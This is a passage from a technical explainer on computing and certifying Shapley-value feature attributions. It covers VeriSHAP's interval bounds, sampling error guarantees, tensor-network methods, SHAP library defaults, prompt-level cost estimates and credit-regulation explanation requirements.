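The weight of each part doesn't depend on the total number of features. After one split, each part has weight 1/2. After splitting both parts on a second feature, the weights are 1/3 for the part that includes both features, 1/3 for the part that excludes both, and 1/6 for each of the two parts that include only one.

In the example, feature 2's interval is 0 to 1 before any split. Splitting on feature 3 gives one part where the marginal contribution is always 0 and another where it is always 1. Each part has weight 1/2, so the Shapley value is exactly 0.5, and the algorithm doesn't have to split on feature 1.

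A part where the network is linear needs no further splits, because the marginal contribution is constant there. A fully linear model therefore gets the exact value without any splits. It is not enough for the marginal contribution itself to be linear, although *Verified SHAP* claims it is. In the example, the marginal contribution before the split is $x_3$, which is linear, but the interval is still 0 to 1.

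An interval can certify a sign long before it shrinks to a point. Suppose that bound propagation puts the marginal contribution of income to a credit score between −0.1 and 0.5. After splits on debt and then on age, the limits are:

| Part | Weight | Limits on income's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Debt known | 1/2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Debt missing, age known | 1/6 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| Debt missing, age missing | 1/3 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

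The weighted averages of the limits are 0.05 and 0.30. Income therefore raised the score, even though its marginal contribution may be negative for some sets.

By default, VeriSHAP splits the parts with the largest product of weight and width, since they add most to the uncertainty. The example splits on age only where debt is missing, because that part had a product of 0.3 after the first split, compared with 0.1 for the other part.

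Repeating this for every feature would waste work, so the full algorithm splits the collection of all $2^n$ sets into parts, bounds the output $v(S)$ on each part, and computes all $n$ intervals from the same bounds. However, it no longer solves linear models immediately. If feature $i$ is undecided in a part, the outputs with and without it have the same bounds, which allow the marginal contribution to have either sign unless the output is constant. An exact solution therefore requires the output to be constant on every part. A linear model with 25 non-zero effects needs $2^{25}$ parts, one for each subset of those 25 features.

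### Results on images and tables

One experiment used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The researchers divided an image of a 2 into 64 patches, treated each patch as a feature, and explained the network's score for the digit 4 using a baseline of zeros. VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds with at most about 2.1 million splits, although 64 patches have more than $10^{19}$ subsets. After 25 seconds, the intervals already showed which regions of the image mattered.

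This was possible because the network's output was constant across many sets, probably in part because of the baseline. Missing patches are set to black, which is also the background of MNIST images, so removing an all-black patch changes nothing. Only the patches with ink matter, and there are far fewer than 64 of them. The result therefore doesn't show that VeriSHAP can solve every game with 64 features.

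The tests on tabular data used small networks with at most three hidden layers of up to 64 neurons. Values for missing features came from 100 background rows. The table shows median times over ten inputs, with a limit of 600 seconds. The half-range columns show the time until every feature's half-range was at most 10% or 1% of the output being explained. ExactSHAP is the SHAP library's routine for evaluating every set of features.

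| Dataset | Sets | ExactSHAP | Half-range 10% | Half-range 1% | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | $2^{16}$ | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | $2^{20}$ | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | $2^{22}$ | Out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | $2^{23}$ | Out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | $2^{25}$ | Out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | $2^{27}$ | Out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | No |
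| Breast Cancer | $2^{30}$ | Out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | No |
| Annealing | $2^{38}$ | Out of memory | 269 s | No | No |
| Sonar | $2^{60}$ | Out of memory | 13 s | No | No |

The exact results are less impressive than they look, because ExactSHAP ran out of memory rather than time. The Auto network has about 1,900 weights, so evaluating it on all $2^{25}$ sets and 100 background rows takes about 6 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in batches in under a minute. The intervals for Annealing and Sonar are stronger evidence, since no enumeration could cover $2^{60}$ sets.

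A half-range of 10% is still wide for 60 features. If their Shapley values were all positive and summed to the output, the average value would be 1.7% of the output, and at most nine could exceed 10%. Most signs would remain undetermined. Longer runs can narrow the range. For one Sonar input, the half-range fell to 1.1% after 400 seconds.

VeriSHAP found no tight intervals for three other datasets: Hepatitis C (28 features), Lung Cancer (56) and Online News (58). The number of features can't be the only reason, since Sonar has 60. The Hepatitis C network has only 16 hidden neurons, so its size isn't the reason either. These three networks had the lowest test accuracies of all the tabular classifiers, at 25%, 57% and 66%. The reason may be that a low-confidence network often has an output close to 0, which makes a tolerance of 10% of the output strict.

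Users can often tell early whether a run will succeed. Across the tabular networks, the half-range before any split had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of parts needed to reach 10%, both on logarithmic scales.

### Checking estimators against certified values

The researchers also compared VeriSHAP with KernelSHAP and TreeMSR (the tree surrogate with a correction) on Mushroom, Default and Auto. They raised each estimator's sample size until it filled the GPU's 48 GB of memory and repeated every run 100 times. Neither estimator matched VeriSHAP's accuracy. At the largest sample size, KernelSHAP's 100 runs took 346, 123 and 351 seconds on the three datasets, while VeriSHAP computed exact values in 25, 133 and 316 seconds.

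The researchers repeated the runs because a single estimate doesn't show how much estimates vary between runs. But sampling methods can compute an error bound from the variance within a single run, so a user who needs one doesn't have to run an estimator 100 times. A single KernelSHAP run took only one to four seconds. VeriSHAP is therefore most useful when the tolerance is very small or no failure probability is acceptable.

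Exact values also let researchers test estimators on neural networks with more features than before. With the dataset mean as the baseline, Leverage SHAP had a lower squared error than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR's results varied widely between datasets, which its tests on large tree-based models had not shown.

A certified interval can help evaluate an estimator even when it doesn't give the exact value. If the interval is 0.05 to 0.30, an estimate of 0.40 has an error between 0.10 and 0.35, and an estimate of 0.20 has an error between 0 and 0.15. For Steel, where exact values were unavailable, *Verified SHAP* uses the distance to the nearest end of the interval as the error and calls it optimistic. However, this measure can also overstate the error, since an estimate of 0.20 would get an error of 0.10 even if it were exactly right.

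Bound propagation could also make sampling more reliable, because bounding a logit over all masks gives the proven limit that Hoeffding's inequality requires, at least for the given input and background rows. If this limit is loose, however, sampling needs many samples.

### Why the hardness results still hold

In the worst case, VeriSHAP has to split until every part contains a single set, so its running time is exponential in the number of features. It is fast only when bound propagation can settle large parts at once.

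The single-coalition game shows how much access to the weights can help. With 100 features and a hidden set of 50, an algorithm that can only query the model has no realistic chance of finding the signs. But a single neuron can compute this game:

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{known members} - \text{known non-members} - 49).$$

The output is 1 if the known features are exactly the 50 members of the hidden set, and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature VeriSHAP splits on, the decision about that feature contradicts the hidden set in one of the two parts, so the neuron's input is at most 0 and the output is 0 throughout that part. Only the other part needs further splits, so VeriSHAP has the exact Shapley values of all 100 features after 100 splits.

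The hardness result for DNF formulas applies even to algorithms that read the weights of a ReLU network computing the formula. Bound propagation runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, there are always-true formulas for which it can't prove that the network always outputs 1. For some networks, its bounds therefore stay loose until VeriSHAP has made a great many splits.

### What limits the method

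Each bound takes longer to compute for a larger network, but the number of splits depends mostly on the function the network computes. On Mushroom, the researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 neurons. The running time grew only linearly with the number of weights, probably because most of the networks had learned similar functions. This evidence comes from one easy dataset with 22 features. For networks that classify colour images, the largest with about 18 million weights, the researchers had to process fewer parts at a time and raised the time limit to two hours.

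The activation function matters too. These are the times for four networks trained on Mushroom:

| Network | Half-range 1% | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 20 s | 25 s |
| Swish | 35 s | 70 s |
| Tanh | 37 s | 670 s |
| ReLU with skip connections | 135 s | 199 s |

VeriSHAP uses CROWN-IBP, a hybrid of CROWN and interval arithmetic, because CROWN, a standard form of linear bound propagation, ran out of memory on every network in the comparison. Interval arithmetic alone found exact values faster than the hybrid, but its half-range for the Sonar input was 28.8% of the output, compared with 1.1% for the hybrid.

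VeriSHAP also needs the network's weights and architecture, so someone who can only query a model can't use it. Its intervals cover baseline and interventional values for a fixed set of background rows, not for the whole population. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can shift the interval limits slightly unless the software accounts for them.

### Architectures with fast exact values

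Another approach is to choose a model whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute. One example is the tensor train, which multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each feature. With a fixed baseline, let $A_j$ be the matrix for feature $j$ if it is known and $B_j$ the matrix if it is missing. The sum of the outputs over all $2^n$ sets is then a single product,

$$(A_1 + B_1)(A_2 + B_2)\cdots(A_n + B_n).$$

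Shapley values also need the total marginal contribution for each set size. To get these totals for feature $i$, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, multiply each other feature's $A_j$ by a number $t$ and put $A_i - B_i$ in feature $i$'s place in the chain. The result is a polynomial in $t$ whose coefficients are the totals, and its values at $n$ different $t$ determine all of them. For feature 2 in $x_1 + x_2x_3$, the polynomial is $t + t^2$. The Shapley weights for sets of size 1 and 2 are 1/6 and 1/3, which gives the correct value of 0.5.

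Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that computing exact interventional Shapley values takes polynomial time for tensor trains and is very fast on parallel processors. For arbitrary tensor networks, the problem is #P-hard. They also show that for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, the problem is hard even with one hidden layer but takes polynomial time if the layer width is fixed. Converting such a network into a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$ times a polynomial, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the number of matching inputs a neuron needs to activate. With $R = 5$, $R^W$ is about 10 million for a width of 10 and $5 \times 10^{44}$ for a width of 64.

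Heidari and colleagues apply their method to other models by fitting a tensor network to them. If the fitted network is within $\varepsilon$ of the model on every set, each Shapley value is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. A good fit on sampled sets doesn't certify this bound, because the error may exceed $\varepsilon$ on other sets. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which fits a tensor network shaped like the input graph, has the same limitation. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) needs no surrogate because it uses the small number of interactions between nodes in these networks.

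Additive models are the simplest case because their output is a sum of terms that each depend on only one or a few features, and the Shapley values of the terms add up to those of the model. With a fixed baseline, a term with two features requires evaluating only four feature sets. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) trains additive models on masked inputs so that a single pass gives the conditional Shapley values. It splits each interaction's effect equally among its features, as with $x_2x_3$ in the example. The accuracy of these values depends on how well the model was trained.

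Enouen and Liu report that additive models with one or two features per term often match the best accuracy on tabular data but are much less accurate than the best models on a bird-classification task with images. For a credit model, training an additive model may therefore be easier than certifying the explanations of a neural network.

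## What practitioners and auditors can claim

The error guarantees that someone can accurately report to a regulator or customer depend on their access to the model and its data. An outside auditor may only be able to send inputs to an API. A bank's validation team usually has customer data as well, and the developer also has the weights.

| Access | Supportable claim | Conditions | Claim to avoid |
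|---|---|---|---|
| API queries only | "With 95% confidence, this feature's Shapley value is between 0.02 and 0.04, relative to this baseline." | The output has known limits, and the model doesn't change during the audit. | "All our estimates are within 10% of the true values." |
| Queries plus data | "With 95% confidence, the value is between 0.02 and 0.04, relative to the population the data come from." | The background rows are independent random draws from that population, with a new one for each order. | "The same holds for conditional Shapley values." |
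| Full weights | "The value is between 0.02 and 0.04," with no failure probability. | A verification method such as VeriSHAP finishes in time, for one baseline or one fixed set of background rows. | "The same holds for the whole population." |

An API adds errors that the sampling bounds don't cover. If it rounds probabilities to whole percentages, each output can be off by up to 0.005 and each marginal contribution by up to 0.01. The estimated Shapley value can then be off by 0.01 no matter how many feature orders the auditor draws. If the provider updates the model during sampling, the estimate mixes the values of two models.

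A provider can also recognise audit queries, because most of them combine the features of two different people. In 2020, Dylan Slack and his co-authors built classifiers that discriminated on real data but switched to a harmless rule on these mixed inputs, so SHAP explanations could fail to show the discrimination. The error bound still holds, but it describes the model's behaviour on inputs that no real applicant would submit.

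### Attributes with little influence

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much an applicant's age affected a credit score between 0 and 1. The auditor is estimating the value of only one feature, so each random order takes two model calls, one with the features that come before age and one with age added. A tolerance of 0.005 with $\delta = 0.05$ takes about 295,000 orders, or 590,000 calls. If the estimate is 0.002, the auditor can write with 95% confidence that the Shapley value of age for this applicant is between -0.007 and 0.007 under the stated value function.

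The estimate doesn't support the claim that age has no influence, because the interval contains many non-zero values. Even a value of exactly 0 would not support it, since positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do for the exclusive-or of two features. Proxies are also a problem, because a model that uses postcodes but not ethnicity gives ethnicity an interventional value of 0, even if the postcode almost determines ethnicity.

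The auditor can't give a percentage error either, because the interval includes 0. If the true value were 0.002, estimating it to within 10% would take about 184 million orders by Hoeffding's inequality.

A direct test is a better way to find out whether age ever matters. The auditor changes only the age in real applications and checks whether the score changes. A single changed score proves that age matters. If no score changes in 3,000 randomly chosen applications, then with 95% confidence the same test would change the score for at most 0.1% of applications.

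### A prompt of 1,000 tokens

Language models have far more input features than credit models. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and let the output be the probability that the model gives a particular answer. A fixed placeholder replaces the missing tokens. To get every token's Shapley value within 0.05 with $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality needs

$$\frac{2}{0.05^2}\ln\frac{2 \times 1000}{0.05} = 800 \times \ln(40{,}000) \approx 8{,}480$$

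random orders. At 1,001 calls per order, that is about 8.5 million calls. Each call processes 1,000 tokens, so at an illustrative price of one dollar per million input tokens, explaining this one answer would cost about $8,500.

Assumptions about the model reduce the count:

| Assumption | Orders | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Output between 0 and 1 | 8,480 | 8.5 million |
| Also, adding a token never lowers the output | 2,120 | 2.1 million |
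| Also, every token's variance is at most 0.001 | 150 | 150,000 |

The last row uses Bernstein's inequality, and nearly all of its 150 orders come from the term that doesn't involve the variance, so a smaller variance would hardly help. If the user doesn't know the variances in advance and the sample variances are all 0.001, the empirical Bernstein bound requires about 740 orders.

Neither assumption is safe for a language model. Adding the word "not" can easily lower the probability of an answer. A token that decides the answer in half of the orders, which is often the kind people want to find, has a variance of 0.25, or 250 times the assumed limit.

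The tolerance of 0.05 is also coarse for so many tokens. If all the Shapley values are non-negative, they sum to at most 1, so at most 20 tokens can reach 0.05. An algorithm that returned 0 for every token would be within the tolerance for the other 980 or more. The 8.5 million calls therefore mostly help locate a few important tokens and estimate their values, and they provide very little information about the rest.

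Leverage SHAP, the method of Musco and Witter, needs far fewer calls if a sum of token effects closely fits the model's outputs. If such a sum is within 0.02 of the output on every set, the constants from the proof for independently drawn sets give about 383,000 calls for the same tolerance. If nothing is known about the fit, the same constants give about 960 million calls, many more than permutation sampling needs.

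Longer answers cause another difficulty. If each of an answer's 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of $2^{-100}$. The Shapley values may then all be far below any practical tolerance, so returning 0 for every token would satisfy the guarantee. The logarithm of the probability is more informative, but it has no lower limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply.

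It is often more sensible to explain sections of the prompt than individual tokens. If the user divides the prompt into 12 sections and treats each as one feature, evaluating all 4,096 sets gives exact values with about 2,000 times fewer calls. A section's value generally isn't the sum of its tokens' values, because the two games have different players. Estimating the value of a single token chosen in advance takes about 2,950 orders at two calls each, or 5,900 calls.

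Published tools use much smaller budgets. Interpreto, a library for explaining text models, uses 20 perturbations in an example of its KernelSHAP function on a text split into words. Twenty perturbations give at most 20 equations, and the requirement that the attributions have the correct sum adds one more. For a text of more than 21 words, infinitely many attributions with the correct sum therefore fit the sampled outputs equally well, and the software has to choose among them by some other rule.

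A different approach assumes that only a few interactions between inputs matter. SPEX, which Justin Kang and his co-authors introduced in 2025, uses this assumption to find interactions in inputs of about 1,000 features. Its accuracy depends on whether the assumption holds for the prompt in question.

### What the SHAP library does by default

Most users never choose $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. They run the SHAP library with its default settings, which determine the budget and some other parts of the result:

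| Component | Default | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sets in KernelExplainer | $2n + 2{,}048$ | 2,248 sets |
| Features kept by KernelExplainer | 10 | At least 90 values of 0 |
| Orders in PermutationExplainer's older interface | 10, each also run in reverse | 2,020 evaluations on every background row |
| Background rows in the Independent masker | At most 100 | 100 rows |

According to SHAP's documentation, KernelExplainer has selected only the top 10 features by default since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025. The reported values must still sum to the full difference between the model's output and its average. Suppose 100 features each have a true value of 0.01. The software reports 0 for 90 of them, and the other ten must sum to 1, so they average 0.1, ten times their true value. A reported 0 may therefore mean only that the software left the feature out. Users can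 change the limit with the `l1_reg` setting.

According to the SHAP documentation, PermutationExplainer runs through each random order forwards and backwards. If the model has interactions among more than two features, ten of these cycles give almost no guarantee of accuracy. For 100 features and outputs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error tolerance of 1.29, which is larger than the whole output range. If the average over a forward and backward cycle has a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual 95% interval after ten cycles is about ±0.06. That error is acceptable for a Shapley value of 0.5 but too large for one of 0.02.

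The library can report error bounds, but doesn't by default. The newer interface also has this option off and sets a default limit of 500 evaluations, according to Tessl's summary of the library's functions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 2,000 evaluations for one forward and backward cycle, so a user has to raise the limit before the calculation can run.

If a user supplies 50,000 background rows to the SHAP library's Independent masker, it uses a sample of 100, which is easy to miss. For 100 features, the worst-case error from so few rows is 0.41 with $\delta = 0.05$. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, logs a message when this happens (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026), but Python hides informational messages like this one by default.

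The SHAP library's main interface also chooses the algorithm automatically. Some of the algorithms group the features into a hierarchy and return Owen values, according to its documentation. Owen values average only over feature orders that respect the grouping, so they can differ from Shapley values. For text, the interface usually chooses one of these grouped methods.

The R function *permshap* gives exact values for up to eight features. For larger problems, it returns a standard error for each value, the number of iterations and whether the calculation converged. By default, it stops when the largest standard error is below 1% of the difference between the largest and smallest Shapley value. If the values run from −0.1 to 0.3, the threshold is 0.004, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±0.008. These intervals rely on a normal approximation and don't include the error from the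 choice of background rows. The permutation method in Python's SHAP library has an option for error bounds but doesn't report standard errors by default, so the *permshap* documentation's claim that it doesn't provide them is true only of the default output.

### What a report should state

Two reports can give different Shapley values for the same applicant and the same model without either being wrong. To make the numbers interpretable, a report should state the following:

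- **Value function.** This includes how the software fills in missing features and whether it treats features separately or in groups.
- **Background data.** The report should say where the rows come from, how many there are, and whether the software used the same rows throughout or drew a new one for each order.
- **Output scale.** An error of 0.05 in the log-odds changes a probability near 0.5 by about 1.2 percentage points, while an error of 0.05 in the probability is 5 points.
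- **$\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.** The report should name the inequality or approximation behind them and say whether $\delta$ covers one feature or all of them.
- **Budget.** Besides the number of orders and model calls, this should include the software version and settings such as a limit on the number of features.
- **Inputs covered.** A guarantee for one applicant doesn't extend to the next.

For a model with 100 features, such a statement could read:

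> For application 1042, the Shapley value of income is estimated at 0.031 on the probability scale. For each of 165,881 feature orders, one of last year's applications was drawn at random to supply the values of missing features. By Hoeffding's inequality, we have 95% confidence that the estimates for all 100 features are within 0.01 of the true values, for this application only.

If a lender explains 1,000 applications this way, it can expect up to 50 of the explanations to contain at least one value outside the tolerance. Making the guarantee hold for all 1,000 at once takes about 304,000 orders per application, 83% more.

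An auditor can describe a whole population with far fewer calls, because the orders for different applicants can contribute to one average. For a single attribute, two calls give one recorded change for a random applicant, and the average change over many applicants estimates the attribute's average Shapley value. This average can hide differences between applicants. If an attribute adds 0.1 for half of the applicants and subtracts 0.1 for the other half, the average is 0.

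Squared Shapley values don't cancel when averaged across applicants, and they are simple to estimate. For each randomly drawn applicant, an auditor can record two changes in the model's output from adding the attribute, each with its own random order and background row, and multiply them. The expected product is the square of that applicant's Shapley value. With 60,000 applicants and 240,000 model calls, the population's mean square is at most 0.01 above the average product, with 95% confidence. If the average product is 0, then the mean square is at most 0.01, so at most 4% of applicants can have a Shapley value of 0.5 or more in absolute value.

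Even an accurate explanation can change greatly when the input changes slightly. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure how far explanations move under small input noise, redundant features, model updates and shifts in the data. They report widespread instability in SHAP and other popular methods. They score stability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the original explanation and the new ones.

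The index depends on the output's units if the distance does. With an ordinary distance, a $\Delta$ of 0.05 for a probability gives a score of 0.95, but the same explanations in percentage points have a $\Delta$ of 5 and a score of 0.17. The index also combines sampling noise with real changes in the Shapley values, which may be correct, for instance if a model treats incomes just above and just below 30,000 differently. With an additive guarantee, a difference of more than $2\varepsilon$ between the estimates for two inputs can't be due to sampling noise alone.

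### Laws that require reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires that the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant be specific and include the principal ones. It doesn't require Shapley values or any other attribution method.

The official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted two methods for credit-scoring systems. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

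For a scorecard that adds up points, both methods rank the factors by their interventional Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value is then the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it in the background data, so the two methods differ only in who is in that data. The commentary's methods have no such direct equivalent for a neural network, because its score is not a sum of points. The commentary also allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but it gives no numerical error tolerance.

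Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a more general right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and education, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no error tolerance and doesn't mention feature attributions.

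It is less clear when this right starts to apply. An earlier copy of the text, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force a few days before that date. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation moved the application date for high-risk systems under Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, but it applies only to decisions that use such systems. An organisation would need legal advice before relying on the later date for Article 86.

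EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in the case of a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. It suggested that telling a person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient. This again involves no error tolerance, and a Shapley value doesn't provide that information.

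### Exact Shapley values that mislead

A Shapley value measures an average contribution, so it can be a poor guide to what a person would have to change. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, show this with a decision tree that has two binary features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

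They explain the input $(1,1)$ and treat all four inputs as equally likely. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, so it can change only if feature 1 changes.

The Shapley values suggest the opposite. The average output is 0.75 with no known features, 1 if feature 1 is known, 1.25 if feature 2 is known, and 1 if both are. Feature 1 adds 0.25 when it joins first and subtracts 0.25 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its value is 0.25. Permutation sampling with enough orders would correctly rank feature 2 first for this game, but a lender who used that ranking to advise an applicant would recommend changing the wrong feature.

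Feature 2 gets its credit from inputs where feature 1 is 0, because it does affect the output there. One could defend the usual value function as a reasonable measure of how much learning each feature shifts the expected output. On this view, the error is reading the result as advice about what to change. Létoffé and colleagues consider the scores themselves unsatisfactory. They attribute the problem to the value function rather than Shapley's averaging rule, and they propose several replacement value functions.

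Switching to another standard value function doesn't reliably help. The features here are independent, so the interventional and conditional values are the same. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 1, which still puts feature 2 first. With a baseline of $(0,1)$, they are −0.5 and 0, which correctly gives feature 1 the larger effect.

The replacements are based on whether a changed output differs noticeably from the original. In the simplest version, an output counts as 1 if it is within some threshold of the original and as 0 otherwise, and $v(S)$ is the average of these numbers. For a threshold of 0.4, feature 1 gets a value of 0.5 and feature 2 gets 0. An API user can calculate this by wrapping the model in one extra line of code. The new output lies between 0 and 1, so the sampling bounds for probabilities apply unchanged. Létoffé and colleagues report that their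 modifications to the SHAP tool remove some of the known problems with a negligible effect on its speed.

The result now depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, changing feature 1 alone no longer counts as a noticeable change, because the output moves only from 1 to 1.5. Both features then get a value of 0.125. (The paper sets the threshold at exactly 0.5 and treats a difference of 0.5 as unnoticeable, which also gives 0.125 for both. Its conclusions about this example require a slightly lower threshold.)

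Averaging can still give credit to a feature that never has to change. Suppose the tree's output were 1 for $(0,0)$ and 2 for $(0,1)$, with the other two outputs unchanged and a threshold of 0.4. Fixing feature 1 is again enough to guarantee the output. Fixing feature 2 is neither sufficient nor necessary, but feature 2 gets a Shapley value of −0.125.

A stricter value function avoids this. It sets $v(S)$ to 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees that the output stays within the threshold, and to 0 otherwise. In both trees, feature 1 then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. But each $v(S)$ is now a claim about all possible values of the missing features. For a neural network, checking that claim is a verification problem that can itself be NP-hard and requires the weights. An auditor who can only query the model can disprove such a guarantee with one counterexample, but cannot prove it unless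 there are few enough inputs to test them all.
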